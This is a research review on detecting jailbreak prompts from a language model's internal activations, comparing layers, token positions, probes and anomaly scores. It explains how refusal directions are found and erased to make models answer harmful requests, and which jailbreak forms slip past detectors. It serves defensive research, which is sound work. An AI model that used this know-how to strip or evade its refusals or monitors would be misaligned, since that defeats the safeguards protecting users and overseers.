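# Which layer and token position of a language model best reveal jailbreak attempts

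## How a detector reads a prompt inside a language model

A jailbreak prompt is written to get a harmful answer from a chat model that would refuse the same request if the user made it openly. The user may wrap the request in a story, rephrase it as a plea, or attach a string of odd characters that a search program has found to work. Developers can screen for such prompts by checking the incoming text, the model's reply, or the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. Checking these numbers takes little extra computation, since the model has to compute them anyway, and it allows a developer to stop a prompt before the model starts to reply. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) timed a small model at 20.7 milliseconds per prompt on a laptop graphics card, and the extra detection step at 0.43 milliseconds.

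Even a short prompt produces millions of these numbers, but a detector usually uses a few thousand, and researchers disagree about which ones to use. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that favours the model's lower layers, other work that favours the lower and middle layers, and other work that favours the deep layers.

### From text to a grid of vectors

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The question "What is the capital of France?" becomes seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the question mark.

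The model then gives every token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters the list has 4,096 entries. At the outset it depends only on which token it belongs to, so that "capital" starts from the same 4,096 numbers in every sentence. The model's 32 layers then revise the vector one after another, and each layer does so in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions in the prompt. The second step, a small neural network known as an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as follows, with *x*ᵢ for the vector of token *i* as it enters a layer (they leave out some details, such as normalisation):

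*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Attn(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ)

new *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ + MLP(*y*ᵢ)

Both steps add to the token's vector rather than replace it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer.

The result is a grid with three dimensions: layer, token and position within the vector. A prompt of 40 tokens in the 32-layer model gives 40 × 32 = 1,280 vectors, or a little over 5.2 million numbers. Many detectors use only one of these vectors, and the layer and token it comes from are the detector's reading point. Other detectors combine all the tokens at a layer by averaging (mean pooling) or by keeping the largest value (max pooling).

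The same layer number can refer to different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is near the end of the 24-layer Qwen models that Llorente-Saguer tested but only a quarter of the way through the 80-layer version of Llama 3, so comparisons between models usually use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Papers also count layers differently. Arditi and colleagues number layers from zero and record the vector at the start of each, while Mia and colleagues treat the initial vectors as entry zero and read each layer's output. A one-layer difference between two papers may therefore come only from how they number layers.

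The choice of token depends mainly on a restriction in the attention step, which lets token *i* draw only on tokens 1 to *i*. In the sample question, the vector of "capital" can reflect "What is the" but not "of France" at any layer, so it cannot show whether the word means a city or a sum of money. The same restriction affects harmful-looking words. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the harmless request "how to kill the lights in my room?", in which the vector of "kill" cannot reflect "the lights".

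The last position is the first whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. If the prompt ends in a question mark, that vector represents only the question mark before the first layer, and attention must add everything else layer by layer. Attention may not bring forward the information a detector needs. The model also predicts its next word from the last vector, and Zhao and colleagues point to evidence that such vectors already carry plans for the words to come.

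### The chat template and its positions

A chat model does not receive the user's question bare. The software around it adds a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message ends. The documentation page Meta's *Llama 3.1* uses the question about France as its example. Without a system message, the optional block of general instructions at the top, the prompt comes to 17 tokens:

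| Position | Tokens | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a marker for the start of the text | template |
| 2–5 | a marker that opens a header, the word "user", a marker that closes the header, a double line break | template |
| 6–12 | What / is / the / capital / of / France / ? | the user's text |
| 13 | a marker for the end of the turn | template |
| 14–17 | a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, a double line break | template |

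Two positions in this example recur in the research. The question mark at position 12 is the last instruction token, which ends the user's text. The double line break at position 17 is the final template token, which comes just before the model's reply. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the user's last message followed by the assistant header. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request. Zhao and colleagues find mainly information about harmfulness at the first position and mainly information about refusal at the second.

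The last instruction token is whatever the user typed last, such as a question mark in one prompt and a noun in another. The final template token is always the same line break, so any difference between two prompts' activations at that position must come from earlier in the text.

"The last token" refers to different tokens in different papers. Llama 2's template closes the user's message with a single bracketed tag and has no assistant header. For Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, Arditi and colleagues give a template that ends in a line break after the word "assistant", while the Qwen2 template that Zhao and colleagues print ends at the word itself. Some experiments use no template, partly because base models, which have had no chat training, do not have one. The last token of the prompt is then the last instruction token.

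### Supervised probes and anomaly scores

Detectors most often classify a prompt from its activation vector with a supervised probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of prompts that people or other models have labelled harmful or benign. In a typical example, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) runs each labelled prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, stores the 4,096 activation values at the last token, and trains a small neural network to predict the label from them. Simpler probes subtract the average benign vector from the average harmful one and measure how far a new prompt's vector lies along the resulting direction.

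An anomaly score measures how far a prompt's vector lies from those of ordinary benign prompts, so it can be fitted without harmful examples. Llorente-Saguer's detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* takes the last-token vectors of 200 safe prompts, finds the direction along which they vary most, and scores a new prompt by how unusual its angle to that direction is. The fitting used no harmful prompts, although Llorente-Saguer did use them to choose the layer. This approach is useful because developers have plenty of ordinary traffic but cannot collect examples of attacks that nobody has yet invented. However, it can also flag prompts that are unusual but innocent.

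Most comparisons of layers and positions have used supervised probes. Mia and colleagues train one on the last token and keep the layer where it classifies best. *SALLIE* (2026) fits a nearest-neighbour classifier to labelled prompts at every layer, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learns a separate harm direction for each layer. These results only partly apply to anomaly scores, which don't use labels. At some layer, harmful and benign prompts might differ slightly but consistently along one direction, while benign prompts differ widely among themselves in topic, length and style. A probe can use its labels to find that direction, but in an anomaly score the larger, irrelevant differences can hide it. Such a layer would do very well in a probe study but could be useless to an anomaly detector.

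### AUROC and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives

Both kinds of detector give each prompt a score, and papers often report two measures of how well those scores separate harmful prompts from benign ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate) is the share of harmful prompts the detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of benign ones.

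Suppose a detector scores 100 benign prompts and ten harmful ones. Ninety-five of the benign prompts score below 4, and the other five get different scores between 7 and 8. Three harmful prompts score 9 and seven score 6. The AUROC is the share of the 1,000 harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. The top three harmful prompts outscore all 100 benign prompts and the other seven outscore 95 each, so the AUROC is (300 + 665) / 1,000 = 0.965, which looks very good. But a threshold that flags only one benign prompt in 100 has to lie between 7 and 8, where it catches three of the ten harmful prompts, so the TPR at 1% FPR is 30%. Lowering the threshold to 5 catches all ten but flags 5% of benign prompts. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, that is 50,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

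Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but a low TPR at a low FPR. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.939 but a TPR of 0.304 at 1% FPR for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters. In the same paper, two ways of fitting a probe differ by 0.007 in average AUROC (0.982 against 0.975) but by 0.091 in TPR (0.797 against 0.706). A layer with a slightly higher AUROC can therefore be much better, or no better, at the false-alarm rates a real service would tolerate.

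The paper also compares probes with anomaly scores, which are fitted on benign prompts alone. Across 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, three supervised methods averaged more than 0.96 AUROC. The anomaly scores stayed below 0.78 AUROC on every model, and their TPR at 1% FPR stayed below 0.05. The comparison somewhat favored the supervised methods, because Llorente-Saguer chose each model's layer by how well a supervised direction performed there. The anomaly scores were tested at that same layer and might have done better at another.

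### Plain requests, disguised requests and the usual prompt sets

A plain harmful request states what the user wants. Arditi and colleagues give as examples a request for a guide to cheating in online exams and one for a virus that destroys data. A jailbreak prompt contains the same kind of request in a form designed to get past the model's refusal. Zhao and colleagues use three forms: algorithmically optimised strings of characters added at the end, rewordings meant to persuade, and ready-made templates into which the attacker inserts the request.

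Whether plain harmful requests or jailbreak prompts are harder to detect depends on the detector. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 95.0% of held-out plain harmful requests but only 72.2% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite tendency for a detector calibrated on benign prompts. The detector flagged between 27% and 92% of plain harmful requests across four models, and on the smaller models it flagged jailbreak prompts far more often, since an instruction to ignore all rules differs sharply from ordinary traffic. A supervised baseline on the same hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.999 on the plain harmful requests, so the hidden states did contain the information needed to detect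 them.

Five public prompt sets supply most of the test material:

- AdvBench consists of 520 harmful instructions, all stated directly.
- HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, 200 of them of the standard kind, and researchers also borrow its jailbreak templates to disguise requests from elsewhere.
- SorryBench sorts harmful requests into 44 classes, some of which chat models often answer without any disguise.
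- Alpaca is a collection of everyday instructions, such as a request for a Memorial Day speech, and serves as the ordinary benign traffic.
- XSTest contributes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, among them "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and hardly any Alpaca prompt does, so a detector that separates the two sets by reading the last instruction token may be detecting full stops unless the punctuation is stripped. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature*, Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier using only the closing punctuation separates the sets with an AUROC above 0.99, and so stripped the punctuation before measuring anything else. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* compares the same sets at the last token and mentions no such step, so its AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.964 may be partly due to punctuation. In that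 paper, Llorente-Saguer does acknowledge that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence pattern, which probably explains why their last-token vectors lie so close together.

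## The last word of the request and the chat-template tokens after it

In experiments, detectors perform differently at the last instruction token and the final template token, even though the model has processed the whole request at both. Researchers first studied the template tokens to find out why chat models refuse harmful requests, and only later used them for detection.

### The refusal direction

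Arditi and colleagues wanted to find the part of the residual stream that makes a chat model refuse. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At one layer and one template token, they averaged the activations of the harmful instructions, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

*r* = mean(harmful activations) − mean(harmless activations)

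Each combination of a layer and a template token after the user's text gives one candidate direction. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it has 160 candidates.

Each candidate then had to show an effect on the model's behaviour. Adding *r* to the activations of a harmless request should make the model refuse it, and removing *r* should make the model answer a harmful one. To remove it, Arditi and colleagues subtracted from every activation, at every layer and token, the part that lies along *r*:

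new *x* = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *x*), where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one

Generating full replies for every candidate would have taken a long time, so they looked at the model's prediction for the first token of its reply. Chat models open their refusals with a few stock phrases, and Llama 3's probability of starting with the "I" of "I cannot" is a good stand-in for its probability of refusing. From each model's candidates, they kept the one whose removal lowered this probability most on 32 held-out harmful instructions, subject to three conditions:

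- adding the direction had to make the model likely to refuse harmless instructions;
- removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged;
- it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last layers might represent only the word "I".

The models refused nearly all of 100 plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, but far fewer after the selected direction was removed. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write along the direction. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of 159 HarmBench requests, compared with 7.0% for the original. Independent developers now publish models with this edit, called abliterated models, for many model families.

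The selected direction came from the final template token in nine of the 13 models. In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 6B, it came from the marker that ends the user's turn, four tokens before the final one, and in Gemma 2B it came from the second-to-last token. The selected layer's relative depth ranged from 0.26 in Llama 2 70B to 0.78 in Qwen 72B, and was between 0.4 and 0.7 in nine models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) later used similar positions, the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B.

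These choices of layer and token position are limited evidence about where detection works best. The selection rule picks the direction that best controls refusal, which may not be the one that best separates harmful prompts from benign ones. The rule also excluded the last fifth of the layers in advance, so the results don't show how well a detector would work there. The experiment also doesn't show what the direction represents. The models refused almost all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the subtraction would have given the same result whether the direction represented "this is harmful" or "I will refuse this." Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, and call theirs a refusal direction only because of what it does.

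There may be more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each switch refusal on or off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering a model with any of them had much the same effect.

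### Refusal without the template tokens

Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the user's text, so the model had to reply straight after the last word of the request. On harmful requests from AdvBench, Llama 2 7B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3%, Llama 3 8B's from 96% to 58.9% and Qwen2 7B's from 98% to 81.3%. When asked for a tutorial on manipulating people, Llama 2 without these tokens gave a cheerful introduction to magic tricks.

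Zhao and colleagues connect this result with a hypothesis that Leong, Yin and colleagues proposed in 2025, called template-anchored safety alignment. It holds that safety training leaves models too dependent on the template tokens when they decide whether to refuse. The drop in refusals is consistent with this, but all three models still refused most of the requests. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that the models continued the user's text instead of replying to it, because the prompt lacked the marker that ends the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have counted such a continuation as an accepted request.

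### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at the other

If the template tokens matter so much for refusal, the last instruction token may carry something else. We can't use ordinary prompts to find out what, because models mostly refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected harmful requests that the model had answered, many of them from SorryBench, and harmless requests that it had refused, such as the XSTest question about strangling options.

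They first worked out two reference points from prompts that the model had handled correctly. At each layer and position, one is the average activation of harmful requests that the model refused, and the other is the average activation of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored each wrongly handled prompt by whichever average its own activation *h* resembles more:

*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, refused harmful average) − cos(*h*, answered harmless average)

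Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A prompt with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.2, which places it with the refused harmful requests. At a position that encodes harmfulness, harmful requests that the model answered should score above zero, and harmless requests that it refused should score below zero. At a position that encodes refusal, the signs should be reversed.

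At the last instruction token, the average scores followed harmfulness in all three models, at most layers. At the final template token, they followed refusal, from the early layers onwards in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in the later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the positions in between and the two tokens before the last instruction token, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where the scores followed harmfulness in all three models, and the pattern was missing in at least one model by the next token, the first of the template.

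Individual prompts varied a good deal around the averages. Zhao and colleagues gave each prompt a harmfulness score, which is *s* at the last instruction token averaged over all layers, and a refusal score, which is the same quantity at the final template token, using averages taken there. Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered had a positive harmfulness score, but others did not, and a detector using the last instruction token would have missed those too.

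### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues steered the model to test whether the differences in its activations affect its behavior. They defined a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the final template token, each as the difference between two average activations. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them at its best layer, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

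A refusal could come from either cause, so the experiment needed a task in which the two would lead to different answers. After each request, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. An answer of "No" sounds like a refusal but here means that the request is harmless.

For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now treated the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

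Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template tokens from which the model produces its answer. At those last tokens, pushing the model towards refusing also pushes it towards "No", the answer it was going to give anyway, so the push could have hidden a change in how the model judged the request. A further experiment makes this less likely, because when they added the refusal direction only to the earlier tokens, where it could not push on the answer directly, it had almost no effect on the model's judgement of harmful requests.

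In a separate test on Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction depends on the kind of harm. They computed harmfulness and refusal directions for each category in a set of labelled harmful requests. The refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those of the other categories, while the harmfulness direction averaged 0.6. They also used the harmfulness directions to make the model call hateful and violent requests harmless. The direction from the same category worked on all of these requests, and the direction from political campaigning worked on 32%. A detector that reads harmfulness at the last instruction token may therefore need examples of each kind of harm it is meant to catch.

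### Latent Guard and its weak cases

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It computes its averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and flags a new prompt if its score is above zero. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, then the percentage for Llama Guard 3. All the jailbreak prompts had succeeded against the model named at the top of the column.

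| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: optimised suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak: persuasive rewording | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak: ready-made template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful requests the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

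Latent Guard did very well on optimised suffixes, even though the last instruction token of such a prompt is the end of a nonsense string. It was much weaker on persuasive prompts. It outperformed Llama Guard 3 on them by a wide margin, but missed more than half of those that had worked on Llama 2 and a quarter of those that had worked on Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues found that a persuasive rewording sometimes pushes the harmfulness score below zero. In those cases the attack changes how harmful the model represents the request to be, as well as whether it refuses, so reading an earlier token than the final template token does not help.

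The template attacks on Qwen2 are harder to explain. Latent Guard caught every template attack on the two Llama models but only 53.5% of those on Qwen2, where Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. Latent Guard's results in the fourth row, which covers plain harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, are also weaker than the cluster results suggest. The last instruction token is supposed to be better for these requests, yet Latent Guard missed more than 40% of them on Llama 3 and Qwen2.

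The table does not include ordinary benign traffic, so it gives little evidence about false alarms. An appendix gives results on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real chatbot conversations. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe prompts on Llama 3, 19.9% on Qwen2 and 64.7% on Llama 2. It caught 31.7%, 34.0% and 72.7% of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 did better than the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions, with 7.4% false alarms and 47.2% of the unsafe prompts caught. Zhao and colleagues attribute these weak results to the small set of examples behind the averages, and another test in the same appendix supports that explanation. On a set of texts that OpenAI released for testing moderation systems, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of the sexual content before they added some examples of the same kind and 94.1% afterward.

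In a separate comparison of detectors on only plain prompts, Llorente-Saguer measured an AUROC of 0.959 and a TPR of 0.576 at 1% FPR for Latent Guard. Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of 0.994 and a TPR of 0.932 on the same prompts.

Latent Guard, which reads the last instruction token, has the practical advantage that it could keep working after someone has trained the refusals out of a model, at least with an attack as narrow as the one Zhao and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, until the models began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data. The harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

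### Reading the last token with and without the template

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature*, Llorente-Saguer came close to measuring how well a trained probe detects harmful prompts at each position, which Zhao and colleagues did not do. The study compares four ways of getting one vector from a layer, using either the last token's vector or max pooling, each with or without the chat template. The template comparison used four chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families.

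The experiment used separate prompts to fit the probes, choose the layer and test the results. Each probe learned a direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Another 50 from each dataset were used to choose the layer, separately for each way of reading. The test set had 670 harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench and 750 benign prompts from Alpaca and XSTest, all without closing punctuation.

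Probes reading the last token of the bare request averaged an AUROC of 0.972 and a TPR of 0.693 at 1% FPR. Adding the chat template and reading its final token raised these averages to 0.993 and 0.908. TPR rose for all four models, with gains ranging from 0.140 for Qwen2.5 to 0.301 for Qwen3.5. Max pooling without the template gave a TPR of 0.813.

This is the best evidence for the final template token, and the gain in TPR is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. The bare request also lacks the template tokens that come before the user's text, so the model processes it without any sign that it is a message to an assistant. Zhao and colleagues read the last instruction token inside the full template, which Llorente-Saguer did not test and which might score above 0.693. Part of the gain may also arise because the last word of a bare request differs from prompt to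 prompt, which adds noise unrelated to harm.

Llorente-Saguer also compared the directions themselves, using chat-templated prompts. The direction from the final template token is a difference of averages, like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, but it was taken from the layer that gave the best detection. It lay about 73° from the direction that a probe found with max pooling, and the angle ranged from 63° to 85° across individual models. Identical directions would be 0° apart, and two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be very near 90° apart. The cosine similarity at 73° is about 0.29, so the two directions overlap a little.

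Although the two directions are far apart, each separated harmful from benign prompts on the other's vectors. The max-pooling direction had an average AUROC of 0.983 at the final template token, and the template direction had 0.940 on the max-pooled vectors. Llorente-Saguer then erased the template direction from all the activations and fitted new probes. The AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 at the final template token but changed by at most 0.020 with max pooling. So the probe at the final template token depends heavily on the template direction, while a max-pooled probe does not need it. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions are separate features or two views of the same feature.

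With max pooling over bare prompts, probes on abliterated models, which are edited to remove refusal, came within 0.003 AUROC of probes on the original chat models, so the edit did not remove the information about harm from the user's words. The study has no equivalent result for the final template token, where the edit should matter most.

### Can both results be right?

Zhao and colleagues found that the final template token mainly encodes refusal, yet Llorente-Saguer detected harmful requests best there. A difference in prompts could explain both results. Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts were plain, and chat models usually refuse plain harmful requests and answer ordinary ones, so a probe that detects only refusal would appear to detect harm very well. If the model accepted a jailbreak prompt, the same probe would score that prompt as benign.

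Zhao and colleagues report several findings that support this account. The harmfulness and refusal scores rise and fall together on prompts that the model handles correctly. On harmful requests that the model answered, the average activation at the final template token was closer to that of harmless requests, as the account predicts. Successful jailbreak prompts generally have a negative refusal score, but some keep a high harmfulness score.

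In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest set of activation changes that would make Llama-3.1-8B refuse jailbreak prompts that had worked on it. Each change replaced part of one token's activation with the corresponding part from the plain version of the request, which the model refuses. Six to eight changes were enough on average. In early layers the changed tokens were mostly in the user's text, and in middle layers they were more often template tokens. Successful jailbreak prompts therefore differ from refused requests at the template tokens in a way that affects at least the first word of the reply.

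The account also implies that if the final template token carried only refusal, a harmless request that the model refuses would look harmful there. Llorente-Saguer's 750 benign test prompts included 250 from XSTest, which was designed to trigger such refusals. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe could flag only about seven of the 750, yet it still detected 90.8% of the harmful prompts. A probe that had learned only refusal could hardly have achieved this if the models refused more than a handful of the XSTest prompts. Without knowing how often such small models refuse those prompts, we can't treat the result as clear evidence for or against the account.

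Other findings suggest that the template token keeps some information about harm even when the model does not refuse. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models to comply, then compared harmless requests with harmful ones that the models now answered, both at the final template token. The two groups still differed, and adding the difference to harmless requests still made the models refuse them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens of the assistant header into the middle of a harmful reply, after the model had begun complying. The activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless content in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. A fresh header may prompt the model to reconsider and form a refusal, so this result does not prove that the tokens encode harmfulness apart from refusal. In one jailbreak that Kumar and Ahuja examined closely, the first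 repair was at the word "assistant" in the template, and it strengthened a feature that normally responds to violent, sexual or illegal requests.

The account therefore holds best in a weaker form, in which refusal is the strongest signal at the final template token but a fainter signal of harm may remain when the model accepts the prompt. Refusal coincides with harm on plain requests, so a probe trained only on those can separate its examples by refusal and does not need the fainter signal. A probe trained on jailbreak prompts that the model accepted might learn to use it. This matters because a detector is most useful on accepted jailbreaks, since the model already refuses most plain harmful requests.

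Neither study ran the experiment that would settle the question. Researchers would need to train the same kind of probe at the last instruction token and at the final template token, with the full template in place both times, and compare the probes' TPR at 1% FPR on plain requests, jailbreak prompts the model refused and jailbreak prompts it accepted. They would also need to test larger models, since Llorente-Saguer compared templates only on models of up to about 1 billion parameters and Zhao and colleagues used none larger than 8 billion.

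## Jailbreak prompts whose harmful content no longer shows at the last token

A jailbreak template can surround a harmful request with paragraphs of role play or instructions, so the model has to carry any evidence of harm through the text that follows the request to the end of the prompt. In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Doda tested whether a probe at the final prompt token still detects the request.

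### Probes trained on plain requests

Doda copied the probe from SafeSwitch, which Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) built to predict harmful replies before the model writes them (*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*). The probe computes 64 weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in the last prompt token's activation vector and uses them to give a verdict of harmful or safe. For training, Han and colleagues paired each harmful SorryBench request with a harmless one that GPT-4 wrote with the same sentence structure, so that the probe could not rely on style.

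Doda used the released probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained equivalent probes for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. Doda made 900 jailbreak prompts for testing by inserting SorryBench requests from outside the training data into HarmBench's jailbreak templates. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe flagged.

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
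| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

Unfamiliar requests can't explain the drop in the second row, because the same probes caught at least 99.2% of the plain requests in AdvBench and at least 96.2% of those in HarmBench. Han and colleagues had already seen a similar failure when their probe missed a harmful instruction that came third in a list, after requests to explain quantum computers and reverse a linked list.

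The false-alarm rate on XSTest's dangerous-looking prompts is high, but it would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Doda reports results at a single threshold, without an AUROC or a TPR at 1% FPR, so it is unclear how many jailbreaks the probes would catch at a lower false-alarm rate.

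Doda does not say which layer the probes read. Han and colleagues got their best pre-reply results from the last few layers, so the probes may read late layers, where evidence that is clear in the middle layers could be weaker.

### A wider probe and the directions it misses

The probes may miss disguised requests because 64 weighted sums are too few to capture what distinguishes them. Doda retrained the probes with up to 1,024 sums. Jailbreak detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. A wider probe can fit its training prompts more closely, but those prompts were all plain, so it can't learn from them how a template changes the final token.

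Doda then examined which differences between prompts the original probes could pick up at all. If two activation vectors give the same 64 sums, the probe gives them the same score, however much they differ otherwise. The 64 sets of weights define a 64-dimensional subspace, and only the part of a difference that lies inside it can affect the score. For a direction *d*, Doda measured this part as a share of the squared length:

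*E*(*d*) = ‖Π*d*‖² / ‖*d*‖², where Π*d* is the part of *d* inside the subspace

On Llama, the probe could use only 3.5% of the difference between the average missed jailbreak and the average benign training prompt. The share was 2.4% on Mistral and 3.2% on OLMo3.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a random direction among 4,096 dimensions would have on average only 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of its squared length inside a 64-dimensional subspace. Even the difference between plain harmful and benign training prompts, which the probe had learned to detect, had only 9.0% to 12.6% inside. That difference is the useful baseline, and the probe picks up the missed jailbreaks' direction between a fifth and two-fifths as well as it picks up the plain one.

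Doda also compared the jailbreaks that the probe caught with those it missed. Inside the subspace, the difference between the two groups pointed in much the same direction as the difference between plain harmful and benign prompts (cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.78). Doda concludes that the probe catches a jailbreak when its final token still resembles that of a plain harmful request. This is plausible, but the probe itself sorted the jailbreaks into the two groups, so they were bound to differ along directions that change its score.

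### Scores at the embedded request

To check whether the evidence was present earlier in the prompt, Doda applied the same probes, without retraining, to every token. To locate the harmful request inside the template, Doda searched each missed jailbreak for the request's exact token sequence.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the probe missed | 250 | 118 | 328 |
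| Misses in which the search found the request | 87 | 65 | 127 |
| Average highest score within the request | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.946 |
| Average score at the final token | 0.174 | 0.168 | 0.121 |

In every jailbreak where the search succeeded, some token of the request scored above the threshold of 0.5 and the final token scored below it. Plain harmful requests did not show this drop. In a sample of 100 per model, their average score at the final token was at least 0.889.

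The search failed for 417 of the 696 misses, or 60%. An exact match fails if the template rewrites or encodes the request, and can fail if the tokeniser splits the words differently inside the template. These cases may behave differently, since an altered request might not score as harmful at any token. The result therefore covers only requests that appear word for word in the jailbreak.

In Doda's tests, a high score at the embedded request is weak evidence that the probe detected harm, because harmless prompts show the same high score followed by the same fall. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as the average at the harmful requests in the missed jailbreaks. The final-token scores were also similar, at 0.229 and 0.174. In a harmless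 prompt the fall is correct, because the later words show that the dangerous-looking ones were innocent. Doda accepts that high mid-prompt scores are unreliable, but did not test harmless requests inside the same templates, which would have shown how much of the pattern is due to harm.

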